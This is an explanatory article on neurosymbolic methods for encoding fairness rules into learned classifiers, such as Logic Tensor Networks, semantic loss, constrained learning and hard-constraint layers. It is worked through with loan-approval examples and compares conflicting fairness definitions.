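# Logical constraints for removing bias from learned models, and their use to encode discrimination

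## Learned models, biased decisions and written rules

Banks, employers and courts use computer models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. Many of these models are *learned*, meaning that engineers use a procedure to derive the steps of a decision from records of past cases, rather than programming the steps themselves. Learned models often treat some groups worse than others, and the field of algorithmic fairness studies why this happens and how to correct it.

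Some researchers try to correct bias in learned models with written rules. A *logical constraint* is a rule, written by a person in formal logic, that a model's outputs should satisfy, such as "two applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision". Methods that combine formal logic with a neural network (a learned model made of many simple numerical units) are called *neurosymbolic*. They are still rarely used for fairness. Kestel and Kern (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Architectures for Algorithmic Fairness*, found only four approaches that explicitly apply them to reducing bias.

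### How a classifier learns

A *classifier* is a model that sorts cases into classes, here "approve" and "refuse". It takes *features*, the facts about a case (income, debts, postcode, years in the current job), and usually returns a number between 0 and 1. The bank approves everyone whose number is above some cut-off. Each past case in the training data also has a *label*, the recorded answer.

Training fits the classifier to the labels. The engineers choose a *loss*, a formula whose value is large when a prediction is far from the label and small when it is close. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the recorded answer. If the record shows an approval and the classifier put approval at 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it put approval at 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. The training program averages the loss over many cases,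 shifts the classifier's internal numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats. In the notation of Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, training looks for the function f that minimises

E[ J(f(x), y) ]

where x stands for the features, y for the label, J for the loss and E for the average over the training data.

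Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) note in *ProbLog4Fairness* that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the output approaches the probability of the label given the features. For a loan model trained on past decisions, that is the share of similar applicants whom the bank approved, whether or not it was right to approve them.

The same paper gives an example in which Mary and John can both repay a loan, but Mary lives in a poor neighbourhood where 10% of creditworthy applicants are denied loans because of prejudice. Mary's chance of getting a loan is therefore 0.9 and John's is 1.0. A classifier that predicts these decisions well gives Mary the lower score, so a bank that lends to the highest-scoring applicants first will lend to John before Mary.

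### Where the bias enters

Mary's case is an example of *label bias*, in which the recorded answers are wrong more often, or wrong in a worse direction, for one group than for another. *Measurement bias* can occur in the features. Adriaensen and colleagues describe a lender that judges job stability by days worked in the past three years, which understates the stability of women who took maternity leave. It can also occur in what the model predicts. One widely used health care algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs, although Black patients have lower costs than equally ill white patients. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that routine validation misses such an error because it tests how well the model predicts the stand-in, not whether the stand-in measures what matters.

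*Historical bias* is harder to call an error. If employers have long discriminated against a group, its members may earn less and actually default on loans more often. The records are then accurate, and so is a model that learns from them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives Amazon's hiring tool, which marked down CVs containing the word "women", as an example of historical bias. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), historical bias is present when a relevant variable depends on a sensitive characteristic "but in principle it should not", a judgement that people have to make because no dataset contains it.

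Collecting more data about the group a model serves badly helps with *representation bias*, where the training data hold too few examples of that group, but often does not help with other kinds of bias. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She adds photographs of women and the detector improves. Her colleague adds records of women to the training data for a model that rates female job candidates too low, and sees no change. His labels are people's ratings of candidates, and more ratings from the same people carry the same prejudice.

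Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how removing people from the training data and mislabelling them each affect a model. They deliberately damaged training data, tested the resulting models on undamaged data, and compared groups by true positive rate (the share of people with a favourable actual outcome whom the model identifies). On Adult, a dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, the gap between men and women started at 0.08. Removing 80% of the women from the training data raised it only to 0.09, and removing all of them raised it to 0.21. Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners had the same effect as removing every woman, and relabelling all of them raised the gap to 0.55. The undamaged test data still contained whatever bias the original dataset had.

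### Three meanings of "bias"

Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a bank for loans. If the bank lent to all of them, 60 of the A applicants and 40 of the B applicants would repay. (A real bank wouldn't know this, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.) A classifier trained on the bank's past decisions approves 60 applicants from A and 40 from B. Whether the classifier is biased depends on how bias is defined.

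In statistics, bias is systematic error, a consistent gap between a model's output and the truth. The totals above do not show whether the model has such an error. If 40 applicants from B would repay, they may be the same 40 the bank approved, in which case the model makes no mistakes about group B. But if only 30 of those approved would repay, the bank has refused ten people from B who would have repaid and lent to ten who will default, and the total is still 40.

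In a second sense, "bias" means unequal outcomes between groups. Here the model approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, a difference of 20 percentage points that fairness researchers call *statistical disparity*. This disparity is present even if every prediction is correct, and anyone with the list of decisions can compute it without knowing who would repay.

The third meaning is unjustified disadvantage, and no count can show whether a disadvantage is unjustified. If B applicants repay less often because employers underpay them, a lender that predicts repayment accurately passes the injustice on. Some people would say the lender has done nothing wrong, and others would say it should not add to the harm. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) argues that an algorithm can reproduce an injustice accurately and so reinforce it. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, draws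 on a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who separated the value-neutral bias of statistics from "bias of moral import". They define the moral kind as unfair discrimination, which means denying people a good or an opportunity, or giving them a bad outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate".

Two of Stinson's cases show the difference between the second and third meanings. In both, alphabetical order sorted people by ethnicity, but only in the first did it put them at a disadvantage. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned online pupils to virtual classes alphabetically. The boards were slow to hire teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late, and most of the pupils with surnames beginning with Z were Chinese-Canadian. At a university exam, alphabetical seating put about 80 students with Z surnames in one hall, all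 but one of them Asian, but that hall had the same desks and lighting as the others.

Writers on the subject often fail to keep these meanings separate. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2020) criticizes technical researchers for either equating bias with discrimination or measuring bias without asking whether anyone suffered discrimination. This criticism still applies. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds that the usual definitions, which compare an algorithm's result with some "truth", leave out both the harm and the social conditions behind it.

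### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that discrimination law or ethics restricts as a basis for decisions. If a model should not use it, the simplest precaution is to delete it from the data. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness.

The Toronto boards sorted by surname, not ethnicity. Stinson calculated that in the 2000 US census, 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames starting with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. A feature that carries information about a protected attribute is a *proxy*. The usual example in lending is where a person lives, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives location as a reason unawareness generally falls short.

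A model learns to use proxies without anyone intending it. If past decisions depended on group membership, then whatever predicts membership also predicts the label, and giving it weight lowers the loss. Several weak clues combined can predict membership as well as one strong clue. To measure how much information about a protected attribute remains after it is deleted, Ceccon and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the attribute from all the other features. They scored it by the chance that it correctly ranks a random member of one group against a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.93 for sex in the Adult dataset, 0.79 for age group in a German credit dataset, and 0.69 for race in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending.

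These scores also help explain when bad labels do the most damage. In the COMPAS data, marking every favourable outcome in the disadvantaged group as unfavourable produced no significant change in the gap between groups. The proxies were too weak for the model to identify the group, so the false labels lowered the true positive rate of both groups. Where proxies were strong, as in Adult, the false labels mostly harmed the group that had them.

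Experiments with deletion support this. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023), removing gender and race from the training data did not make the models more equitable. Ceccon and colleagues found that deleting the proxies as well weakens the effect of biased labels, but in the 2023 experiments every classifier predicted less well without the strongly correlated features. A postcode may reflect real differences in people's ability to repay as well as prejudice against those who live there, and deleting the column discards both.

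### A loan rule in words and in symbols

A written rule can be more selective than deletion, because it can state which differences between applicants may affect a decision and which may not. Take this one: *if an applicant from group A and an applicant from group B carry the same risk, the bank approves both or neither.*

A rule in logic consists of *predicates* joined by a few symbols. A predicate is a property or relation that holds or fails to hold. A(x) means "x belongs to group A", B(y) means "y belongs to group B", Approve(x) means "the model approves x", and SameRisk(x, y) means "x and y carry the same risk".

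| Symbol | Read as | When the expression is true |
|---|---|---|
| ¬P | not P | P is false |
| P ∧ Q | P and Q | both are true |
| P → Q | if P, then Q | in every case except P true and Q false |
| P ↔ Q | P if and only if Q | both are true or both are false |
| ∀x | for all x | what follows holds for every x |
| ∃x | there exists an x | what follows holds for at least one x |

The loan rule then becomes:

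∀x ∀y ( A(x) ∧ B(y) ∧ SameRisk(x, y) → ( Approve(x) ↔ Approve(y) ) )

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024) use a rule of nearly this form in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*. It requires that people in the same risk category receive equivalent outcomes, whichever group they belong to.

If the rule used → instead of ↔ between the two approvals, it would work in only one direction. The bank could not approve the A applicant and refuse the equally risky B applicant, but it could do the reverse.

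A model breaks the original rule if a single offending pair exists:

∃x ∃y ( A(x) ∧ B(y) ∧ SameRisk(x, y) ∧ ¬( Approve(x) ↔ Approve(y) ) )

Approval totals of 60 and 40 do not show whether such a pair exists. If every low-risk applicant is approved and every high-risk applicant is rejected, the rule holds and the 20-point difference remains. Researchers have turned many other ideas of fairness into formulas, and some would rule out the difference.

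Kestel and Kern distinguish two uses for such formulas. Bias detection checks whether a model's decisions satisfy the formula, and bias mitigation uses the formula to shape those decisions, for instance during training. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021) attempted both in *Neural-symbolic integration for fairness in AI*, using data about income, credit risk and reoffending. The first question is how well written rules can find and remove the bias in a learned model.

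The second question is whether a person who can write a rule to change how a model treats group B could also use a rule to put discrimination into a model that did not have it. This question arises because the tools are general. *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* (Seo, Arık and colleagues, 2021) presents a training method for "any kind of rule defined for inputs and outputs", with examples from physics, retail and health care. A bank's own lending heuristics would also qualify.

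## How a written rule acts on a neural network

Neural networks are usually trained by making small changes to their internal numbers, called *weights*, to gradually lower the loss. A logical formula doesn't fit this method because it is either true or false. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who scores below 0.5, and a rule requires it to approve a certain applicant. Raising that applicant's score from 0.30 to 0.31 is a step in the right direction, but the rule is still broken, so the formula provides no signal for training.

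One solution is to turn the formula into a penalty that shrinks gradually as the outputs come closer to satisfying it. This *soft constraint* discourages the model from breaking the rule during training, but the finished model can still break it. The alternative is a *hard constraint*, where engineers build the model so that no setting of the weights can produce an output that breaks the rule.

*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve et al., 2025) explains the difference between soft and hard constraints with an alarm that should sound whenever there is a burglary or an earthquake. In the soft version, three networks separately predict burglary, earthquake and alarm, and training penalises predictions that break this rule. In the hard version, networks predict only burglary and earthquake, and the program works out the alarm from those predictions, so the rule always holds.

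Whether engineers need a penalty or a hard constraint depends on why they want the rule. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) lists three aims in the research: better performance, learning from less data, and guaranteed compliance. A penalty can improve performance and reduce the data needed, but only a hard constraint guarantees compliance.

A single loan applicant can show how the methods differ. The rule is that the bank approves every low-risk applicant:

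∀x ( LowRisk(x) → Approve(x) )

This applicant is low-risk, but the network gives approval a probability of only 0.3.

### Degrees of truth

A *Logic Tensor Network* (LTN) allows a statement to be partly true. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, treat each predicate as a function, often a neural network, that returns a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Approve(x) is then simply the classifier's output. Fuzzy logic, the branch of logic that deals in such degrees, has several ways of combining them. Badreddine and colleagues favour the following, where P is true to degree u and Q to degree v:

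| Expression | Degree of truth |
|---|---|
| ¬P (not P) | 1 − u |
| P ∧ Q (P and Q) | uv |
| P ∨ Q (P or Q) | u + v − uv |
| P → Q (if P, then Q) | 1 − u + uv |

When u and v are exactly 0 or 1, these agree with ordinary logic. For the applicant, u is 1 and v is 0.3, so the rule is true to degree 1 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.3.

"For all" becomes a kind of average. If the rule is true to degrees a₁ to aₙ for n applicants, its *satisfaction level* over the whole group is

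1 − ( (1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)^p )^(1/p)

The formula takes each applicant's shortfall from full truth, averages the shortfalls and subtracts the result from 1. Engineers choose a number p that sets how heavily the worst cases count. If three applicants have truth values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, the satisfaction level is 0.70 at p = 1, 0.59 at p = 2 and 0.37 at p = 10. As p grows, the level approaches 0.3, the lowest of the three truth values. When p is small, exceptions to the rule lower the level less. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) still uses this formula and explains it with the example of approved and rejected loan applications.

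Training minimises a loss equal to 1 minus the satisfaction level. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016), an earlier paper with the same main title, treats minimising the loss as equivalent to maximising satisfaction.

The bank's past decisions can also enter the training as formulas. A recorded approval becomes Approve(x), and a recorded refusal becomes ¬Approve(x). If the bank refused the applicant in the example, satisfying the record requires a low score and satisfying the rule requires a high one. If the training program combines their truth values with the same average at p = 2, the best score for the applicant is 0.5, which is the bank's cut-off. If the engineers give the record three times the weight of the rule, the best score is 0.25, and the bank refuses a low-risk applicant even though training has found the best score.

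A high satisfaction level can also be misleading. An "if" statement is fully true of everyone who doesn't meet its condition, and those people raise the average. Suppose only ten of 1,000 applicants are low-risk, and the network gives each of the ten a score of 0.3. At p = 2 the satisfaction level is 0.93, yet the bank refuses every applicant the rule was meant to protect. Badreddine and colleagues provide a remedy, the *guarded quantifier*, which averages only over people who meet the condition. It lowers the satisfaction level from 0.833 to 0.75 in their three-case example, and would lower it from 0.93 to 0.3 in the bank example.

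Another problem arises if LowRisk is itself a network in training. The expression 1 − u + uv rises when v goes up, but also when u goes down. With u at 0.9 and v at 0.3, the rule is true to degree 0.37. Lowering u to 0.5 raises that to 0.65, so training can improve the rule's score by rating the applicant as riskier, without making approval more likely. Engineers can prevent this by taking LowRisk from the data and keeping it fixed.

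### The probability that the rule holds

*Semantic loss* starts from probabilities instead of degrees of truth. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*, treat each output of the network as the probability of an independent yes-or-no event. To find the loss for a rule, a program considers every possible combination of yes and no, adds up the probabilities of the combinations that satisfy the rule, and takes minus the logarithm of the total:

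semantic loss = − ln P(the outputs satisfy the rule)

The example has only two combinations, approve and refuse. Approve satisfies the rule and has probability 0.3, so the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. Cross-entropy would give the same loss if the records showed that the bank had approved the applicant. For a rule this simple, semantic loss therefore has the same effect as adding a corrected label to the training data.

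The two methods differ more on complicated rules. Semantic loss depends only on which outcomes a rule allows, so rewording the rule in a logically equivalent way leaves the loss unchanged. In fuzzy logic, the same rewording can change the loss. For example, "The bank approves or does not approve" is true whatever the bank does, so its semantic loss is zero. But with an approval score of 0.3, the LTN formulas give it a truth degree of only 0.3 + 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.79. Two engineers using fuzzy logic could therefore write the same fairness rule in two equivalent ways and train different models.

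Semantic loss can take much more computation, however. Each additional yes-or-no output doubles the number of combinations, and computing the total is, in general, at least as hard as the hardest problems in the class computer scientists call NP. Ahmed and colleagues address this by first compiling the rule into a circuit, a network of "and" and "or" steps that reuses shared calculations. The time to compute the loss is then proportional to the size of the circuit. In practice many rules have enough repeated structure to keep the circuit small, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the rule. An LTN needs only one calculation for each combination of people the rule covers, but a rule comparing every member of one group of 100 with every member of another group the same size still covers 10,000 pairs.

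The table below shows both methods applied to the rule that the bank approves both of two applicants or neither. The LTN computes ↔ as two "if" statements joined by "and". Neither method's number measures quite what a person might mean by "the two applicants get the same decision".

| Approval scores | Decisions at a cut-off of 0.5 | Degree of truth (LTN) | Probability that the rule holds |
|---|---|---|---|
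| 0.60 and 0.60 | both approved | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 0.95 and 0.60 | both approved | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | one approved, one refused | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Two applicants with identical scores of 0.60 do worse on both measures than a pair with scores of 0.95 and 0.60. Both measures favor confident agreement, so training can improve the result by raising only one applicant's score, which widens the gap between the two. The pair that breaks the rule gets almost the same marks as the pair with identical scores.

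Once training ends, neither penalty has any further effect on the model. If the network gives the next low-risk applicant a score of 0.3, the bank refuses the loan. Min and Azizan (2024) point out in *HardNet* that soft constraints are least reliable for inputs far from the training data. For a lender, those inputs may be applicants from groups it has rarely served.

### Setting the strength of the rule

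Engineers usually add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × rule loss

The number λ sets how much the rule counts, and developers must choose it before training. If λ is too small, the rule has little effect on the network. If it is too large, the network's predictions may become useless. A value that works for one dataset may fail on another. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) argue in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* that even when learning theory shows that a low total training loss will carry over to new cases, the rule's part of that loss may still be too high.

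Their alternative is to state the requirement as a limit. Training looks for the model f that minimises

E[ J(f(x), y) ] subject to E[ R(f(x)) ] ≤ c

where J is the ordinary loss, R is the loss for breaking the rule and c is the most that the engineers will accept on average. One of their examples limits how far a prediction may change when a protected attribute such as gender changes.

To solve this, the training program works with a single expression, the *Lagrangian*:

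average J + μ × ( average R − c )

The *multiplier* μ has the same role as λ, but the program adjusts it during training. The program changes the weights to lower the expression and changes μ, which cannot go below zero, to raise it. While the average rule loss is above the limit, the bracket is positive and μ rises, which increases the penalty for breaking the rule. Once the average is below the limit, the bracket is negative and μ falls back towards zero. For example, if c is 0.2 and the average rule loss is 0.5, a program that changes μ by a tenth of the bracket adds 0.03 to μ at each step.

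A model can meet a limit on an average and still break the rule for some individuals. Suppose R is semantic loss, nine low-risk applicants have approval scores of 0.9, and the applicant in the example has 0.3. The average loss is about 0.22, so the model meets a limit of 0.25, but the bank still refuses the tenth applicant. Chamon and Ribeiro's framework also allows a limit for each person, but this requires a separate multiplier for every case in the training data.

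Unlike a fixed penalty, this method comes with a guarantee for new people from the same population as the training data. Chamon and Ribeiro prove that, with enough data, there is a high probability that the average rule loss will exceed its limit by at most a small margin ε. An individual limit holds for all but a fraction ε of people. The data needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many cases. Each requirement needs its own sample, so a limit on errors within group B is less dependable when the data include fewer people from group B.

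That proof assumes that the program finds the best model within the limits. This is difficult for neural networks, for which even finding a model that meets the limits can be hard. Chamon and Ribeiro show that, under some further conditions, the version with multipliers gives nearly the same guarantee. Using a limited family of networks can lower accuracy, but the requirements still hold to within the margin.

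Seo and colleagues leave the strength of the rule open until after training. Their method, DeepCTRL, has two *encoders*, parts of the network that turn an input into an intermediate list of numbers. One encoder specialises in the labelled data and the other in the rule. A mixing weight α, between 0 and 1, multiplies the rule encoder's numbers, and 1 − α multiplies the data encoder's. The same weights apply to the losses:

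α × rule loss + (1 − α) × task loss

The program also rescales the task loss at the start so that neither part dominates the other. For each batch of training cases, it draws α at random, usually close to 0 or 1, so the network learns to work with the rule almost off, almost fully on, and at settings in between. After training, the user chooses α and can change it for each prediction without retraining.

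DeepCTRL can also handle rules that have no convenient formula. To train a network on the rule that higher blood pressure means a higher risk of heart disease, the program slightly raises a patient's blood pressure in the data and penalises the network if the predicted risk falls.

Seo and colleagues tested how well a chosen strength carries over to new cases. They simulated a double pendulum with friction, whose total energy should never rise, and set DeepCTRL's α so that more than 90% of predictions obeyed this rule on the data used for tuning. On new data, 80.2% of DeepCTRL's predictions obeyed it, compared with 71.6% when they tuned a fixed penalty in the same way.

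They also suggest that if predictions are most accurate at a high α, the rule probably fits the data. This test makes sense for pendulums. In lending, accuracy may be measured against the bank's past decisions, and if those were prejudiced, a rule against the prejudice will look like a bad fit.

### Layers that cannot break the rule

A hard constraint is usually an extra layer at the end of the network, which changes any output that would break the rule. *MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) first rewrites the rule in disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is a set of conditions joined by "and". Each alternative gets its own branch, a calculation that turns any number the network produces into one that meets that alternative's conditions. The network also learns which branch to use.

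For example, if the rule is that an output x must be at least 2 or at most −2, there are two branches. One passes x through a function g that never returns a negative number and then adds 2, so the result is always at least 2. The other subtracts g's output from −2, so the result is always at most −2. The output therefore obeys the rule whichever branch the network picks.

The loan applicant's case needs only one branch, which must make the classifier's raw score positive. The classifier computes this score before it gives a probability. A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and the applicant's probability of 0.3 corresponds to a raw score of about −0.85. Hoernle and colleagues use g(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), which turns −0.85 into 0.36, corresponding to a probability of 0.59. The output is therefore "approve", as it would be for any other raw score, including that of someone quite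 unlike anyone in the training data.

Hoernle and colleagues compared their method, MultiplexNet, with a penalty on CIFAR100, a collection of images in 100 classes that fall into 20 broader groups. The rule required the network to be confident about an image's group. It could be unsure whether an image showed a maple or an oak, but not whether it showed a maple or a tractor. An ordinary network satisfied the rule for 83.8% of images, a network trained with a penalty for 85.8%, and MultiplexNet for all of them. MultiplexNet was almost as accurate as the ordinary network, identifying the exact class for 74.4% of images against 75.0%. But it chose the correct group for only 85.4% of images, so for the other 14.6% it satisfied the rule while being confident in the wrong group.

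The computation grows with the number of branches. A rule that the bank approves both of two applicants or neither has two branches. If all the pairs go into one formula, applying the rule to two pairs gives four branches, and applying it to 20 pairs gives more than a million. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, therefore rate MultiplexNet as consistent with its rules but not efficient. Their layer sets the probability of every rule-breaking output to zero and scales up the rest until they add to 1. For the applicant, "refuse" drops from 0.7 to 0 and "approve" rises from 0.3 to 1. The layer uses compiled circuits, so it is fast when the circuit is small.

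The main difficulty with hard constraints is still applying them to large problems, although the latest work has reduced it. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) works out in advance how each decision limits the later ones. When the model runs, a layer takes the decisions in order and shifts the probabilities just far enough to make a permitted option the most likely. The paper tests this on finding routes across maps from the game Warcraft, where the chosen squares must form a connected path. On maps of 30 by 30 squares, CASPER always produced a valid path, while earlier exact methods ran out of time and approximate methods produced one less than 7% of the time. The advance work can take a lot of computation, because it has to look for combinations of rules that conflict.

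The three layers all approve the loan applicant, but with different scores. MultiplexNet's branch gives 0.59, the semantic probabilistic layer gives 1, and CASPER gives 0.505 with the small safety margin that Konathala and colleagues use in one of their examples. If the bank approves everyone above 0.5, the difference has no effect. If it raises its cut-off to 0.6, or can fund only some applicants and lends to the highest scorers first, the applicant at 0.505 may not get a loan. The guarantee covers the output as the engineers expected it to be used, and the bank can undo it by using the output differently.

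A hard layer may also lower one person's score when it raises another's. Min and Azizan's HardNet moves a network's outputs to nearby values that satisfy a set of inequalities. In one of their examples, the first output must be at least as large as the second, the network produces 3 and 5, and the layer changes them to 4 and 4. If these were two applicants' credit scores, one would rise and the other would fall by the same amount, even if the person who wrote the rule intended only the increase.

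### Do fairness constraints hold "by design"?

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys more than 300 publications and concludes that neurosymbolic methods have a special advantage for fairness. It says that logical constraints are "satisfied by design rather than as a post-hoc approximation" and so give stronger guarantees than a penalty added to the loss. The method it describes is the Logic Tensor Network.

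An LTN uses a penalty as its loss, so the claim is wrong about LTNs. *NeuPSL* (2022), which compares several neurosymbolic methods, describes learning in an LTN as optimisation under constraints "relaxed into a loss function". Popoola and Sheppard themselves explain that LTNs enforce a fairness formula through satisfaction "during training". If a trained LTN gives a low-risk applicant a score of 0.3, it has no mechanism for changing that score.

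Some constraints in an LTN hold by design. Badreddine and colleagues note that engineers can fix the form of a predicate in advance, for example with an output layer that forces the scores for a set of classes to add up to 1. The network's structure guarantees this whatever the weights are, but it does not guarantee that the network will satisfy a fairness formula that engineers add to the training objective.

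Hard layers such as MultiplexNet and the semantic probabilistic layer do guarantee a rule "by design", but only for outputs that the network produces together. They can enforce "approve every low-risk applicant" because the layer can check each applicant separately. A rule that two people with the same risk get the same decision is harder to enforce. If one applies on Monday and the other on Tuesday, the layer never processes their scores together, so the bank would need to record Monday's decision and build it into Tuesday's rule. Fairness rules about approval rates apply to a whole population, so a single decision can't satisfy or break them.

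Even a rule that a layer can check depends on the predicates in it. The layer might approve everyone whom a second network classifies as low-risk. If that network learned from records that understate how reliably group B repays, it may classify creditworthy applicants from group B as high-risk. The rule will not help these applicants, although the model satisfies it every time.

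## Writing fairness as a formula

The loan rule used so far, that applicants with the same risk get the same decision, is only one definition of fairness. Kestel and Kern list many others. Some compare groups, some compare individuals, and some depend on whether a protected attribute caused the decision. Anyone who writes a fairness constraint has to choose among them because several conflict.

In the formulas below, P(approve | A) means the probability that the bank approves an applicant from group A. Everything after the bar is a condition, so P(approve | repay, A) is the probability of approval for someone in group A who would repay.

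### Definitions that compare groups

*Statistical parity* requires groups to receive favourable decisions at the same rate:

P(approve | A) = P(approve | B)

The formula does not depend on whether applicants would repay. Of the 200 applicants from earlier, 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. The bank could check group A carefully and approve 50 people who will all repay, then approve 50 people from group B at random. That satisfies parity, but only about 20 of the 50 approved in B would repay, and about 20 creditworthy people in B would be refused. Greco, Alberici and colleagues (2023), in *Declarative Encoding of Fairness in Logic Tensor Networks*, acknowledge that group definitions of fairness can favour unqualified people. They still use parity in their experiments, partly because it expresses an even distribution of resources.

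*Equalized odds* compares the groups' error rates instead:

P(approve | repay, A) = P(approve | repay, B)

P(approve | default, A) = P(approve | default, B)

The first line means that the groups have the same true positive rate, and the second that they have the same false positive rate. Both rates depend on what the bank counts as the right answer. If it uses its own past decisions as labels, a model that copies them all has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups. The model then satisfies equalized odds, and every refusal that came from prejudice against Mary's neighbourhood counts as correct.

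*Predictive parity* requires an approval to be equally reliable in both groups:

P(repay | approve, A) = P(repay | approve, B)

A bank could approve all 60 creditworthy people in A and only five of the 40 in B. Everyone it approved would repay, so the formula holds. The bank would violate the stricter version that Kestel and Kern use, which also requires the people it refused to be equally likely to repay in each group.

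### Definitions that compare individuals

*Individual fairness* requires similar people to get similar decisions. The usual formula limits how quickly a model's scores may change from one person to the next:

difference between two scores ≤ k × distance between the two people

Someone has to choose the number k and a way to measure distance, and Kestel and Kern point out that a suitable measure is often hard to find. If the measure includes postcode, Mary and John are far apart, so the formula allows the bank to score them differently. The formula also suits scores better than decisions. Two almost identical applicants could score 0.499 and 0.501, and a cut-off of 0.5 would give them opposite decisions.

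Such a formula is easy to get wrong. Kestel and Kern print the inequality reversed, with the distance between the people on the smaller side. Two identical applicants could then get opposite decisions, because the distance between them is zero, which satisfies the inequality whatever the decisions are.

*Counterfactual fairness* requires that a person's decision would be the same had their protected attribute been different. Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness*, write it as

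P(Ŷ = y | S = s, X = x) = P(Ŷ[S←s′] = y | S = s, X = x)

where S is the protected attribute, X is the other features and Ŷ is the model's prediction. The expression Ŷ[S←s′] means the prediction after changing the attribute from s to s′, along with everything that the attribute influences.

Counterfactual fairness is stricter than the rule that two applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision, because it also counts those knock-on changes. If the lender that judges job stability by recent days worked deletes sex from its data, it satisfies the simpler rule, since changing only an applicant's recorded sex has no effect on her score. Under counterfactual fairness, the lender must also work out how many days she would have worked as a man. If she has been on maternity leave, her score would probably rise.

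Nobody can observe that other life. Heilmann and colleagues estimate it from a *causal graph*, a diagram people draw to show which features influence which, and a model that learns the size of each influence from data. A mistake in the diagram can hide discrimination. If ethnicity affects where people live but the diagram has no arrow from ethnicity to neighbourhood, Mary's counterfactual still lives in the same poor neighbourhood. The bank can then mark both of them down for living there and still satisfy the formula.

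*Monotonicity* requires that a better record never lowers a score. If z is the feature in question and x is everything else, then

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every δ > 0

Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, show how easily a learned model breaks this rule. They trained a neural network to predict who would pass the bar exam from a law school admission test and a grade average. Among people who scored 15 on the test, the network rated those with a grade average of 2.7 more likely to pass than those with 3.5. But monotonicity constrains only the direction of an effect, so a model could add a great deal to a group A applicant's score for each year of work and almost nothing to a group B applicant's, and still satisfy the formula.

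Wang and Gupta also use monotonicity to favour disadvantaged people, by requiring that someone from group B never score lower than someone from group A with the same record. This doesn't guarantee parity. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and 60 in A and 40 in B have strong records while the rest have weak ones. The bank approves 90% of the strong applicants in A and 95% of those in B, and 10% of the weak applicants in A and 15% of those in B. Group B does better at both levels, yet the bank approves 58 people from A and 47 from B, because more people in A have strong records.

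Wang and Gupta prove a limit on this gap. Group A's approval rate can be at most C times group B's, where C is the largest ratio, across all records, of the share of group A with a given record to the share of group B with that record. Here C is 60/40, or 1.5. Parity, however, does not stop a bank from penalising people with good records, since a bank that approves only the 50 weakest applicants in each group satisfies it.

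### Why a bank cannot satisfy them all

A perfect predictor approves the 60 people in A and the 40 in B who would repay. It makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds, but its approval rates differ by 0.20, so it violates parity. To reach parity, the bank has to get some decisions wrong. If it approves 50 people from each group with as few mistakes as possible, it refuses ten people in A who would repay and lends to ten in B who would not.

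| Approved in A and B | Wrong decisions | True positive rates in A and B | False positive rates in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 0 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0 and 0 |
| 50 and 50 | 20 | 0.83 and 1.00 | 0 and 0.17 |
| 40 and 40 | 20 | 0.67 and 1.00 | 0 and 0 |
| 60 and 60 | 20 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0 and 0.33 |

If the bank makes the same number of loans in each group, anywhere from 40 to 60, it will make at least 20 wrong decisions, but the number it picks determines whom they affect. At 40, it refuses 20 creditworthy people in A, while at 60 it makes 20 loans in B that will go bad. The parity formula allows both, so a bank that loses more from a default than from a missed customer would choose 40.

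The bank can satisfy both parity and equalized odds here only if its approvals don't depend on who will repay. Suppose both groups have a true positive rate of t and a false positive rate of f. The bank then approves 60t + 40f people from A and 40t + 60f from B, a difference of 20(t − f). The difference is zero only if t equals f, so people who will default must be as likely to get a loan as people who will repay. A lottery that approves half of all applicants satisfies both constraints, but about half of its decisions are wrong.

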